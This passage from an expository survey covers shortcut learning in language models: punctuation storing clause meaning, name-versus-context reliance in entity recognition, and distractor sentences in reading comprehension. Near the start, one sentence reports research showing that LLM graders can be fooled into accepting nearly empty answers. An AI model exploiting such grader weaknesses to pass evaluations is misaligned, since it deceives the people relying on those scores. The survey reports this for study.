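Søgaard and colleagues conclude that the parser without punctuation outperforms all the ordinary ones whenever punctuation is nonstandard. Their results on real informal text are less clear. The parser without punctuation scored 2.2 points higher than the ordinary version on texts about football, 0.7 higher on reviews and 0.2 higher on Twitter posts, but 0.6 lower on Yahoo Answers. On Twitter, two of the other ordinary parsers beat it.

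Punctuation is even less dependable in transcribed speech, because the speech recogniser has to predict where the marks go. *When Can You Prune Your Network?* (2026) studied parsing of spoken Naija, or Nigerian Pidgin. Scores were 4.1 points lower when the test data contained punctuation, and leaving punctuation out of the training data gave the same or better results.

Large language models can also react strongly to a single character. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) shows that changing only the character that separates the examples in a prompt can put any of the tested models at the top of the ranking. The separator contains no information about the right answers, so this sensitivity is a fault, though the models have not necessarily learned to link a character to an answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a related weakness in language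 models used as graders, which can accept nearly empty answers as correct.

### How a comma can hold the meaning of a clause

The list of numbers that represents a token, called its vector, changes from layer to layer. At the start, the vector for a comma is the same in every text apart from information about its position. Attention then mixes in information from other tokens. In a model like GPT-2, which can draw only on earlier tokens, this happens in four steps:

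1. An attention head computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine how much one token draws on another, and values contain the information that passes between them.
2. The head compares the comma's query with the keys of the comma and all earlier tokens. It turns the results into weights w_j that add up to 1.
3. The head multiplies each token's value v_j by its weight and adds the sum to the comma's vector h. In simplified form, new h = h + sum over j of w_j v_j.
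4. In a later layer, another head can give the comma a high weight when it updates the last token, from which the model makes its prediction. The comma's value now includes information from the clause before it.

Suppose a text begins "Jack loves parties," and one number in each token's value measures sentiment, with +1 for "loves" and 0 for the other tokens. If the comma gives "loves" a weight of 0.6, the comma's own sentiment number becomes +0.6. If the text says "hates" instead, with a value of −1, the comma's number becomes −0.6. The model therefore represents the same comma differently in the two texts.

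A comma is a convenient place to store a clause's meaning because it comes after the clause, so the model can use the whole clause when processing it. A comma also has little meaning of its own to preserve. BERT adds a special token to each input to collect information for classification. GPT-2 has no such token, and punctuation may come to serve a similar purpose during training.

### How to tell a cue from a store

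An attribution score cannot distinguish a comma that acts as a misleading cue from one where the model stores sentence meaning. Replacing the comma with a blank may stop the model from collecting the clause's meaning at that position, so a comma used for storage can also get a high score. Deleting the comma has the same weakness. A more informative test compares the effect of changing the mark in the text with the effect of changing what the model stores there.

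| Change | Expected result if the mark is a cue | Expected result if the mark is a store |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the mark in the text and keep the meaning | The prediction moves towards the label associated with the new mark | The prediction mostly stays the same, if the model can store the clause at the new mark |
| Keep the text, but replace the vector at the mark with one from a sentence that has the same mark and the opposite meaning | The prediction stays the same | The prediction moves towards the other sentence's label |

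Changing the mark's vector is a stronger test than changing the text, because the mark is the same in both sentences and so cannot explain a difference. A new mark in the text may simply disturb the model, as the TREC-6 results suggest. San Joaquin and Skubacz changed only the text, so their classifier may have used full stops as a cue, as a store of sentence meaning, or as both.

### Commas in film reviews

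The best evidence for storage comes from Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, and began by looking for a single direction in its vectors that separates positive from negative words. If d is this direction, with length 1, the sentiment in a token's vector h is the product h · d. The researchers could then remove the sentiment and leave the rest of the vector as it was:

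h' = h − (h · d − m) d

Here m is the average of h · d over the dataset, so every altered token ends up with the same average sentiment.

They applied this to film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST-2. They added "Review Sentiment:" to each review and kept only the reviews that contained a comma and that the model labelled correctly. Accuracy therefore starts at 100%, and guessing would give 50%. The table also shows the change in the score gap, which is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong labels.

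| What the researchers removed | Accuracy | Change in score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, at every token | 62% | −71% |
| Random directions, at every token | over 99% | under 1% |
| Sentiment direction, at commas only | 82% | −18% |
| All differences between commas | 81% | −17% |

Removing sentiment at the commas alone lowered accuracy by 18 points, almost half of the 38 points lost when the researchers removed it everywhere. This is a large share, since they had not selected reviews in which the comma follows an opinion. Measured by the score gap, however, the commas account for only a quarter of the effect (18 out of 71). Replacing the whole comma vector with an average one did about as much damage as removing only its sentiment, so the commas seem to contribute almost nothing but sentiment to this task.

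A second experiment in the same study replaced the vectors' content directly. It used short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, both receive an invitation to a gala, and the text ends with "Jack feels very". The model has to choose between words like "excited" and "nervous". *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024), the updated paper, describes three versions of the experiment. In each, the researchers replaced some of the values in one story with those from a matching story with "loves" and "hates" swapped.

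The score gap fell by 38% when the researchers replaced the values at the words before the comma, by 37% when they replaced only those at the commas and full stops, and by 75% when they replaced all of them. The punctuation was the same in both stories, so a preference for commas cannot explain these results. The researchers kept the attention weights fixed because the model might otherwise have drawn less on the altered commas, so the 37% measures how much the model's original processing depended on information at the punctuation marks.

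They also traced part of the path this information takes through the model. Several attention heads drew mainly on the comma after "Jack loves parties" and passed the information to the second "Jack" and to "feels". Later heads used those two words to choose the ending. Given a short review followed by "Conclusion: This movie is", GPT-2 instead collected the sentiment at the word "movie" near the end. Punctuation is therefore only one of the places where a model can store the meaning of earlier text.

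Storage seems to matter more as the text gets longer. When the rest of the story directly followed the preference, replacing the values at the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing those at the words before them. With 10 irrelevant tokens in between, the ratio was 0.63, and with 22 it was 1.15. Tigges and colleagues also report storage at punctuation in GPT-2 and in Gemma, Qwen and StableLM models.

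### Full stops in logic problems

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, used a stricter test on a different task. They fine-tuned three small models, GPT-2 (124 million weights), a DeepSeek model (1.3 billion) and a Gemma model (2 billion), to label problems such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" as true, false or unknown. All three labelled at least 93% of new problems correctly.

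The researchers then replaced token vectors with zeros, one layer at a time. They called punctuation necessary in a layer if accuracy collapsed when they zeroed only the full stops and question marks. They called it sufficient if accuracy stayed high when they zeroed everything else.

Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, but in only one of DeepSeek's 24. In Gemma, it was sufficient in three layers but never both necessary and sufficient.

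In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark alone was both necessary and sufficient. This is less striking than it sounds, because the question mark comes at the end of the problem and GPT-2 classifiers usually take their prediction from the last token. If this one did too, the information had to reach the question mark by the final layer, and any other token in that position would have been just as important. Some of the drop in accuracy may also come from the unfamiliar input, as with deleted words.

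The full stops give better evidence of storage. In a problem that began "Dave is nice.", Chauhan and colleagues replaced the vector of the first full stop with that of the full stop after "Ben is purple." They then asked "Is Ben purple?", although the text never mentioned Ben. DeepSeek answered as if the text included the missing sentence about 60% of the time when they made the change in layer 4, but only about 20% of the time in other layers. GPT-2's results also peaked in layer 4, while the change had little effect on Gemma in any layer. In DeepSeek and GPT-2, then, the full stop briefly holds information about the sentence before it.

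The weak result for Gemma seems to conflict with the sentiment study, which found storage in a Gemma model, but the two studies used different tasks and standards of evidence. The commas in Pythia accounted for up to half of the effect on film reviews, but they would probably have failed the test of necessity and sufficiency, because the model still labelled 82% of the reviews correctly after the sentiment was removed from the commas. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that Gemma's longer context window or its training on another model's outputs could explain the difference. Comparing three models that differ in many other ways can't establish either explanation, and all three are very small by 2026 standards.

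### Recovering earlier text from one token

If punctuation stores the meaning of earlier text, it should be possible to recover some of that text from the punctuation mark's vectors. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, trained a model to do this from a single token. They scored each token i by how improbable the true preceding text was, given the token's combined vectors e_i:

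C_i = −log P(preceding text | e_i)

A low score means the token holds a lot of information about the text before it. Punctuation and determiners such as "the" had the lowest scores in all the OPT, Phi and Llama models tested, and nouns had some of the highest. Since "the" usually comes at the start of a phrase, a token apparently doesn't need to end a clause to store this information, and having little meaning of its own may matter more.

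A model may not use information that is present in a vector, so the researchers also deleted all punctuation from the input of four language models. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on a test that hides relevant facts in a long text. The larger loss on long texts is consistent with the sentiment study, where storage mattered more over longer distances. But punctuation also shows where one fact ends and the next begins, so removing it could make a long text harder to read even for a model that stores nothing in punctuation.

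*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026) offers only indirect evidence on this question. It examines how the direction of one token's vector relates to the length of the others, and calls a token a repelling magnet if vectors that point in a similar direction tend to be short. In the early layers, these were mostly function words like "the" and "was" and, in one example, the full stop. When the researchers zeroed the strongest repelling magnets in BERT's early layers, its accuracy at identifying parts of speech fell from 91% to below 10%, while its performance on tasks that depend on meaning fell little. This suggests that such tokens matter for grammar early in processing, but the test did not separate full stops from function words or measure what information they held.

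## Named-entity recognition: the name or its context

In named-entity recognition, a classifier finds the names in a text and labels each one with a type, usually person, place or organisation. It does this by labelling every word, with an extra label for words that aren't part of a name. In "Nicholas Romanov abdicated the throne in 1917", it should label the first two words as a person. The name itself is evidence for this, because Nicholas is a common first name and many Slavic surnames end in "-ov". The context is evidence too, because only a person can abdicate.

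In named-entity recognition, the keyword is the name, and relying on it often gives the right label, as relying on "superb" does in a review. But in "Obama is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture", Obama is a Japanese city, and a classifier that relies only on the name will label it a person.

Researchers usually score the task with F1, which combines precision P (the share of the names a system marks that are correct) and recall R (the share of the real names it finds):

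F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A system with a precision of 90% and a recall of 60% has an F1 of 72. The most common test is CoNLL-2003, a collection of news articles in which names are labelled as person, place, organisation or miscellaneous.

### Words without sentences and sentences without words

Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of evidence in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* by giving some systems a single word without its sentence and others the sentence without the word. The simplest system assigned each word its most frequent label in the training data. The table shows F1 scores on CoNLL, on Wikipedia articles (after training on CoNLL) and on MUC-6, an older news collection with its own training set.

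| System | CoNLL | Wikipedia | MUC-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 67.7 | 39.8 | 65.2 |
| LSTM, context only | 59.8 | 30.2 | 61.1 |
| LSTM, word and context | 91.0 | 63.6 | 90.9 |
| BERT, word only | 80.3 | 58.0 | 76.5 |
| BERT, context only | 51.6 | 52.2 | 73.5 |
| BERT, word and context | 92.5 | 75.2 | 96.7 |

On all three collections, a table of memorised words beat an LSTM that was given everything except the word it had to label. Memorising works well on CoNLL because 65% of the name words in its test set also occur in the training set. The figure is only 42% for the Wikipedia articles, where the table scored much lower than on CoNLL.

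The context-only scores are approximate. The researchers hid one word at a time, so the context for "Marco" in "Marco Jakobs" still contained the surname. They also fine-tuned BERT on complete sentences and replaced words with a placeholder only at test time. BERT had not seen this placeholder in fine-tuning, which may have lowered its score. The LSTM, in contrast, had learned the task without seeing the word.

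Context can be a shortcut too. In the CoNLL test set, 32% of the organisations are teams in sports results such as "France 0 Italy 1", so a number after a name is good evidence for an organisation. The Wikipedia articles contain no such results, which may be one reason the context-only LSTM scored just 30.2 on them.

The balance between name and context is different in relation extraction, where a classifier identifies how two named things are related, for example whether a person founded a company. In *Learning from Context or Names?*, Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020) found that BERT scored 57.0 with the context alone, 46.6 with the names alone and 68.3 with both. Replacing each name with its type gave 68.6, so the names seem to have helped BERT mainly by indicating their types.

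Agarwal and colleagues conclude that entity recognisers rely too much on the words themselves. Part of their evidence comes from an LSTM with adjustable weights, called gates, for the word and the context. The word's average weight was 0.83 for names the system labelled correctly and 0.65 for names it got wrong, while the context's weight was 0.91 in both cases. But the network may give unfamiliar words a low weight and then mislabel them because the context isn't enough.

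### How often context settles the type

Ignoring the context should count as a fault in a classifier only where the context is enough to determine the word's type. To find out how often it is, Agarwal and colleagues took 200 CoNLL words that the context-only LSTM had labelled wrongly, hid each word, and asked three people to choose its type or mark it as not a name. The majority answer was right for 23.5% of the words and wrong for 55.5%, and there was no majority for the other 21%. In a sentence about the granddaughter of "___'s Fascist dictator Benito Mussolini", the hidden word was "Italy", but the majority chose person.

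When people saw only the words, they labelled 132 of the same 200 correctly (66%). Some of their mistakes came from the dataset's peculiarities. For example, "Philadelphia" is usually a sports team in CoNLL, but people who saw the word alone called it a place.

These 200 words are harder than average to guess from context, because the LSTM had failed on them. Of 20 words that the LSTM had labelled correctly, people labelled 17 correctly. Even so, the results suggest that the sentence alone is often not enough to determine the entity type, and that relying heavily on names is reasonable for ordinary news.

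BERT correctly labelled 49% of the hidden words on which people had failed, so the context can contain more information than people's answers show. Perhaps BERT had learned patterns in the corpus that a casual reader doesn't know.

The researchers also calculated how much a system could gain by combining the evidence better. If it could always choose the right answer whenever full BERT, word-only BERT or context-only BERT gave it, F1 on the Wikipedia articles would rise from 75.2 to 90.1. This is an upper limit, because a real system has to choose without access to the right answer, and the best of three guesses will usually score higher than a single guess.

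### Replacing names with random words

Another way to remove the evidence in names is to replace them. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition*, did this with ACE2005, a dataset that also marks common nouns and pronouns when they refer to people or places. They trained and tested BERT on three versions of the data:

- With the original names, it scored an F1 of 81.8.
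- With each name replaced by a random string of words, the same one throughout, it scored 62.3. "Putin", for example, always became "the united". BERT could still memorise that "the united" is a person, but the string doesn't look like a name.
- With a different random string for every occurrence, it scored 51.6. Only the context was now informative.

In the original data, BERT's recall was 89% for names that also occurred in training and 79% for new ones. When the names were replaced with consistent random strings, recall fell to 76% and 47%. BERT therefore seems to recognise new names largely by their form, such as a first name followed by a surname, or a final word like "Street".

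Lin and colleagues also conclude that seeing the same names in training and testing makes a model less likely to learn to use the context. Their evidence is that BERT had higher recall on unseen strings when every occurrence had its own string (54%) than when strings repeated (47%). But the two figures cover different examples. In the first case, nearly the whole test set is unseen, including common names that may appear in easier contexts. The conclusion may be right, but this comparison doesn't establish it.

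Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) object in *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* that random replacement creates examples nobody could label. In "James won the league", the winner could be a person or a team, and only the name shows which. Random strings are also unlike the text BERT was pretrained on. Lin and colleagues concede that some of their examples are ambiguous, but reply that ordinary text contains such cases too. For instance, a short message praising "La La Land" makes sense only to someone who knows it is a film.

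That is a good argument for letting classifiers use names, but it doesn't address the objection. The F1 of 51.6 reflects both sentences where BERT failed to use the context and sentences where the context didn't help, and the experiment with people suggests that there are many of the second kind.

### The NRB test set

Ghaddar and colleagues therefore built a test set from real sentences in which the context does settle the type. They called it NRB, after "name regularity bias", their term for relying on a name and disregarding the context. They chose the sentences in five steps:

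1. They started from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles a term can refer to. The page for "Bromwich" lists a town, a football club and the rugby player Kenny Bromwich.
2. They looked up the type of each article's subject in Freebase, a public database, and assumed that the term has this type throughout the article. They kept only single capitalised words, so that finding where a name begins and ends would be easy.
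3. They ran a widely used entity recogniser from Stanford and kept sentences where it gave the name a wrong type with a confidence above 0.85. It labelled Kenny Bromwich an organisation with a confidence of 0.97.
4. They also required a context-only tagger to choose the right type, with a probability at least 0.25 above the next one. This tagger was a simple language model of five-word sequences, trained on Wikipedia text in which types had replaced the names. It tries each type in place of the name and compares how probable the sentence becomes. For the sentence about Fukui Prefecture, it gave place 0.61, organisation 0.28 and person 0.11.
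5. A person checked the sentences and removed the faulty ones, only 1.3% of the total.

This left 5,275 sentences in which a nearby clue points to the right type and the name tends to suggest a different one. As a control, the researchers collected 5,192 sentences in which the same names have their expected type, such as Obama the president. The context in these sentences gives little indication of the type, so a system can do well by relying on the name. A low score on the control set would mean the system has trouble with Wikipedia text in general.

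The table gives F1 scores for five systems trained on CoNLL. The three LSTM systems train a new network on fixed representations from a pretrained language model (Flair, ELMo or BERT). For the last two rows, the researchers fine-tuned the language model itself, using SpanBERT, a version of BERT whose pretraining masks stretches of several words.

| System | CoNLL test | NRB | Control set |
|---|---|---|---|
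| Flair with LSTM | 93.0 | 27.6 | 99.6 |
| ELMo with LSTM | 92.5 | 31.7 | 98.2 |
| BERT with LSTM | 91.9 | 38.3 | 98.1 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 92.2 | 75.5 | 98.7 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 92.9 | 75.6 | 98.5 |

All five systems scored about 92 or 93 on the standard CoNLL test, but fine-tuned BERT scored about twice as high on NRB as the best LSTM system. Flair had the highest score on CoNLL and the lowest on NRB, so choosing a system by its CoNLL score could mean choosing the one that uses context least. The systems found the boundaries of more than 99% of the names in NRB, so nearly all their errors were in the types they assigned. The control scores rule out a general difficulty with Wikipedia text as the cause of these errors.

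The NRB scores don't show how often these systems make mistakes on ordinary text, because the researchers selected sentences that the Stanford recogniser had confidently mislabelled. These sentences may also be hardest for systems that resemble that recogniser. The large gap between systems is more informative than the individual scores.

### Why fine-tuned BERT uses context more

Ghaddar and colleagues considered several explanations for BERT's advantage. Better input representations can't explain it, because the BERT-LSTM system also used BERT's representations and scored only 38.3. That low score also makes it unlikely that BERT did well just because its pretraining text included Wikipedia.

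Size doesn't fully explain BERT's advantage over the LSTM systems either. Enlarging the ELMo system made it worse on NRB, and BERT-large did no better than BERT-base. A BERT cut down to four layers still scored 52, well above the LSTM systems, although the drop from 75.5 suggests that the number of layers matters to some extent. BERT's better ability to connect distant words probably doesn't explain the advantage, because the clues in NRB are within a few words of the name.

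The researchers then fine-tuned BERT models with random weights everywhere except the embedding layer, which turns tokens into their initial vectors. These models scored no better on NRB than the LSTM systems, so BERT's advantage depends on pretraining.

They credit the masked-word task in particular. To recover a hidden word, BERT has to use the words around it, and it needs the same skill to recognise from context that Obama is a city. Fine-tuning makes only small changes to the weights over a few passes through the data, so BERT keeps much of this skill. An LSTM on top of fixed representations starts untrained and can reduce its training error quickly by learning which names go with which types.

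This explanation is plausible, but the experiment with random weights supports only part of it. The experiment compares pretraining with almost no pretraining, and the models with random weights were also 12% to 15% worse on the standard tests. Showing that masking itself matters would require fine-tuning a similar model pretrained on a different task, such as predicting the next word.

### Three ways to make the name less reliable

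If BERT learns to use context by predicting hidden words, fine-tuning should work better when it preserves the effects of that training or repeats it. Ghaddar and colleagues tried three changes to fine-tuning, none of which used NRB sentences.

**Masking** adds a copy of a training sentence with the name hidden, so that BERT has to infer the name's type from the context. The researchers did this only for names with at least three ordinary words directly before or after them, which make up about 35% of the names in CoNLL.

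**Freezing** keeps the lower half of BERT's layers as they were after pretraining. Like the NFL methods in sentiment analysis, it is meant to limit how far fine-tuning can move a model from its pretrained state.

**Adversarial noise** makes the name point to the wrong type. For 80% of the names with enough context, the method picks a false type at random, for instance person for "New York". It then adds a learned vector e to the vector x of each token in the name:

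x' = x + e(place → person)

There is one noise vector for each pair of true and false types, or 12 for CoNLL's four types. The main model trains to predict the true type, place, from the altered input. At the same time, the noise vectors and an extra output layer train to predict the false type, person, so the noise comes to look like evidence for a person. Since the name is now misleading, the main model can reduce its errors only by giving more weight to the context. At test time there is no noise.

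The table shows BERT-large's F1 on NRB after training on CoNLL or on OntoNotes, a dataset four times as large.

| Fine-tuning | Trained on CoNLL | Trained on OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6 | 75.4 |
| Masking | 82.9 | 77.3 |
| Freezing | 83.1 | 79.8 |
| Noise | 86.1 | 85.8 |
| Masking and freezing | 85.5 | 80.6 |
| Noise and masking | 87.7 | 87.6 |
| Noise and freezing | 88.4 | 88.1 |
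| All three | 89.7 | 88.8 |

Noise was the most effective single change with both training sets. On CoNLL, the separate gains add up to 25.3 points, but the three changes together gained only 14.1, so they must correct many of the same errors. Together they still closed more than half the gap to a perfect score. Using four times as much ordinary training data made no difference.

The changes barely lowered BERT's scores on other text. With all three, its score stayed at 92.8 on the CoNLL test and fell from 98.6 to 97.9 on the control set. The unchanged CoNLL score confirms that better use of context hardly raises scores on the standard test.

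The gains extend beyond NRB. When the researchers shuffled the names in the CoNLL test set among all types, so that a place name could replace a person's name, the full combination raised BERT's score from 25.5 to 38.6. Some sentences in this test are unanswerable, as with Lin and colleagues' random strings, but that can't explain an improvement. On machine-translated versions of NRB in seven other languages, BERT-type models gained between 3 and 10 points.

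### Large language models

Large language models can do this task by writing out the sentence with labels around the names. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 9 billion weights. The best, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 93.9 on CoNLL, compared with 91.7 for an ordinary BERT tagger. Scores on this test have therefore barely moved in years, and we can learn little from them about how the newer models reach their answers.

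Zhan and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorised which names go with which labels. When they replaced the labels with the letters A to D and fine-tuned again, average scores changed by less than 0.2 points. They concluded that the models don't rely on memorised pairs. But fine-tuning can teach a model that "Paris" goes with C as easily as that it goes with "place". The test shows that the models don't need meaningful label names, but it doesn't show whether they use the entity's name or its context.

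Zhan and colleagues' analysis of errors bears more directly on whether models rely on the name or its context. Llama chose the wrong entity type in 38% of its errors, compared with 29% for a specialised BERT system. In "Permian cash prices", Llama labelled "Permian" a place, while the dataset counts it as miscellaneous because the word is used as an adjective. Zhan and colleagues suggest that knowledge from pretraining overrode the dataset's rules. The error is consistent with reliance on names, though a reader who didn't know the rule might make the same choice.

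Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, tested for the bias directly. They collected about 12,000 real personal names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. The surname Adomite, for example, is one letter away from the mineral adamite. They put each name into short texts where either meaning would fit. In one, "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site" is followed by a sentence about a culprit.

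All but one of the 12 language models had a recall of at least 96% on popular American first names. GPT-5-mini found 86% of the unusual names, GPT-5 found 72% and GPT-4o found 69%. Names that resemble minerals were the hardest, and GPT-5 found only 12% of them.

These errors differ from those on NRB because the texts deliberately leave the type open, so a model that takes Adomite for a mineral is relying on the spelling but isn't ignoring a decisive clue. People made similar mistakes. In a survey of names the models often got wrong, volunteers recognised 66% of them as human overall, and 33% of the mineral-like ones. The errors still matter when a company uses a language model to remove names from private documents, because people with unusual names get less protection.

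This gap is much smaller for newer models. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash found 92% to 93% of the unusual names. Adding an example and a warning about odd-looking names to the prompt also raised the older Gemini 2.5 Flash from 78% to 95%, although the example closely resembled the test.

A name can also prompt a model to recall facts that the text doesn't contain. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) measures this by comparing a language model's answers about a public figure with its answers about an invented name. The three models tested recognised nearly all the public figures and recalled their gender and age correctly more than 97% of the time, so they could fill a gap in almost any of the texts from memory. When the text conflicted with their memory, the models usually followed the text, with accuracy above 96% on every attribute except occupation.

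*A Reasoning Paradigm for Named Entity Recognition* (2025) attributes the problem to training that goes straight from text to label, which it argues rewards the shortest path to an answer. It instead trains models to reason about each name before labeling it. Its model with 1.7 billion parameters reached an average F1 of 65.1, higher than many larger models. But an average score can't show whether the improvement comes from better use of context. Checking that would require a test like NRB.

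### Names with several types in a Sanskrit epic

The most recent evidence on misleading names comes from the Mahābhārata, where one name often belongs to several beings or things. Aśvatthāman, for example, is both a warrior and an elephant. *Padārtha* (Sarkar, Ray and colleagues, 2026) labels 108,335 names in the epic with 18 types, including humans, gods, sages and animals. Its test set contains 1,227 cases where the correct type is not the name's most frequent one. The table shows the results for these cases, in percent.

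| Model | Right type | Wrong type | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuRIL, fine-tuned | 24.2 | 32.6 | 43.2 |
| Gemma 12B, fine-tuned | 25.3 | 27.4 | 47.4 |
| Qwen 7B, fine-tuned | 31.8 | 32.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemma 12B, five examples | 17.7 | 28.9 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, five examples | 59.5 | 27.1 | 13.3 |

MuRIL, a BERT-type model for Indian languages, found and correctly labelled only 24.2% of these names, compared with 72.5% of all the test names that had occurred in its training data. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models fall back on a name's most frequent type. This is the most likely explanation, but their figures don't separate that type from other wrong types, so they don't show how often the models fall back on it.

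A partial-input test suggests that context is the better evidence here. Sarkar and colleagues trained one version of MuRIL on the names alone and another on the sentences with the names hidden, then measured how much each input helped:

information = log2( p(right type | input) / p(right type) )

An input that raises the probability of the right type from 1/4 to 1/2 provides one bit. On average, the context provided 1.19 bits and the name −0.31, so the name-only model did worse than one that used only the frequency of each type. On CoNLL, single words had been more useful than their context. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of test verses, which favoured rare names. About half of the names in the test set never occur in the training data, so a model can't have memorised their types.

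With only instructions and five examples for each verse, Gemini was right about twice as often as the fine-tuned models on the 1,227 difficult names. Its greater general ability is a better explanation than the absence of fine-tuning, because Gemma did worse with five examples than after fine-tuning. The epic is also widely available online, so Gemini may have seen it in pretraining.

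## Reading comprehension: matching words between question and passage

A reading comprehension model answers questions about a passage. SQuAD, the best-known dataset for the task, contains about 108,000 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph. One paragraph states that the Panthers used a practice facility at San Jose State and that the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The right answer to "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" is "Stanford University".

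Extractive question answering is a kind of classification in which the labels are positions in the passage. The model gives each token i a score s_i for starting the answer and a score e_i for ending it. Its answer is the stretch from token i to token j with the highest sum s_i + e_j, where j can't come before i. In multiple-choice question answering, the model instead chooses among a few written options, usually four.

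A fixed keyword is little help in extractive questions, because the right position changes from one question to the next. The shortcuts depend on how the question, the passage and the answer relate to each other. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, compared three of them:

- Answer position: take the answer from the first sentence of the passage.
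- Word matching: take the answer from the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question.
- Type matching: find a phrase of the expected kind, such as a date for a question that begins with "when".

Answer position is clearly spurious, but the other two are partly legitimate. A careful reader also looks for a sentence on the same subject as the question and knows that "where" asks for a place. These habits become shortcuts when a model relies on them alone. The example passage gives a practice site for both teams, so only the word "Broncos" identifies the right answer.

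Multiple-choice questions are closer to natural language inference. Some words can be more common in right options than in wrong ones, just as "nobody" is more common in SNLI's contradictions, and a model can also pick the option that shares the most words with the passage.

### Distractor sentences

A model that relies on word matching should fail when the passage contains a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added such a sentence to the end of SQuAD passages. They built it in four steps, shown here for the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

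1. They changed the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. The question became "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. They chose a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a list with 26 types. In this case it was "Central Park".
3. About 50 grammar rules turned the new question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
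4. Five crowdworkers each corrected the statement, and three others removed versions that were ungrammatical or contradicted the real answer.

This left up to five sentences per question. In the main test, Jia and Liang tried each one on a model and kept the one that led to the worst answer. In a milder test, they added a randomly chosen one. They scored answers with F1, which measures the overlap between the words of the predicted and correct answers. For example, "Broncos" instead of "Denver Broncos" has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%, for an F1 of 67%.

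| | No distractor | Random distractor | Worst distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen models, average F1 | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People, F1 | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The best-known result, the fall from 75% to 36%, somewhat overstates the effect, because anyone who makes occasional mistakes will score lower on the worst of several attempts. People lost 13 points in the same test. With random distractors, the models still lost 29 points, compared with only 3 for people.

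When a distractor turned a correct answer into a wrong one in the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, the wrong answer came from the distractor 96.6% of the time. For people, the figure was 27.3%, so most of their errors were unrelated to the distractor.

Word matching explains which questions the models still got right. A distractor that changes one word of a long question still shares many words with it, but changing one word of a short question can make the distractor irrelevant. Of the questions that one model still answered correctly, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it now got wrong. The model also did better when the question repeated four consecutive words from the original passage, which makes it harder for a distractor to match the question more closely than the real answer sentence does.

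Jia and Liang also added ten words chosen by trial and error, without regard for grammar, which lowered the average F1 of four models from 75.7 to 6.7. When the search could use only common English words and didn't deliberately include words from the question, F1 still fell to 46.1. Word matching therefore can't be the only weakness, and unfamiliar text must also confuse the models.

Training on distractors helped mainly against distractors of the same kind. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF, an LSTM-based model, on SQuAD plus automatically generated distractors. Its F1 with distractors rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and its score on ordinary passages barely changed. But when they put the distractor at the start of the passage and used different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean", the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the ordinary one. It had apparently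 learned new shortcuts, ignoring the last sentence and rejecting the usual fake answers. Because Jia and Liang changed the position and the fake answers at the same time, the result doesn't show which shortcut mattered more.

### Question words that models ignore

Attribution helps explain why some distractors work and others fail. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) used integrated gradients to score how much each question word influenced the answers of one of the best SQuAD models of the time. In "Who did Kubiak take the place of after Super Bowl XXIV?", the word "Super" got a low score. A distractor about "Champ Bowl XXV" misled the model, as one would expect if it made little use of the words that identified the bowl.

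They checked this pattern on 1,000 distractors for questions that the model originally answered correctly. Distractors that lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective changed the answer 37% of the time, compared with 60% for the rest. The scores therefore contain some information about which words the model uses. However, a distractor that lacks an important word may also share fewer words with the question overall, which could explain part of the difference.

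Restoring an important word from the question can make a failed distractor mislead the model. When asked who was Count of Melfi, the model wasn't misled by "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco", but it was misled by "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Melfi". This suggests that the model relies on matching words, but in three of the five published examples the researchers also moved the distractor to the start of the passage, which may have contributed to the effect.

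The same study found that a model that answers questions about images kept more than half of its accuracy when the researchers deleted every question word except "color". But the model kept 44% of its accuracy even with no question at all, because it could often guess a likely answer from the image.

### Input reduction

Input reduction approaches the problem from the other side. It removes the least important words and checks how little of the question the model needs. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, applied it to SQuAD questions and left the passages intact:

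1. Score each question word by how much deleting it lowers the probability of the model's original answer. The researchers approximated these scores with gradients to save time.
2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
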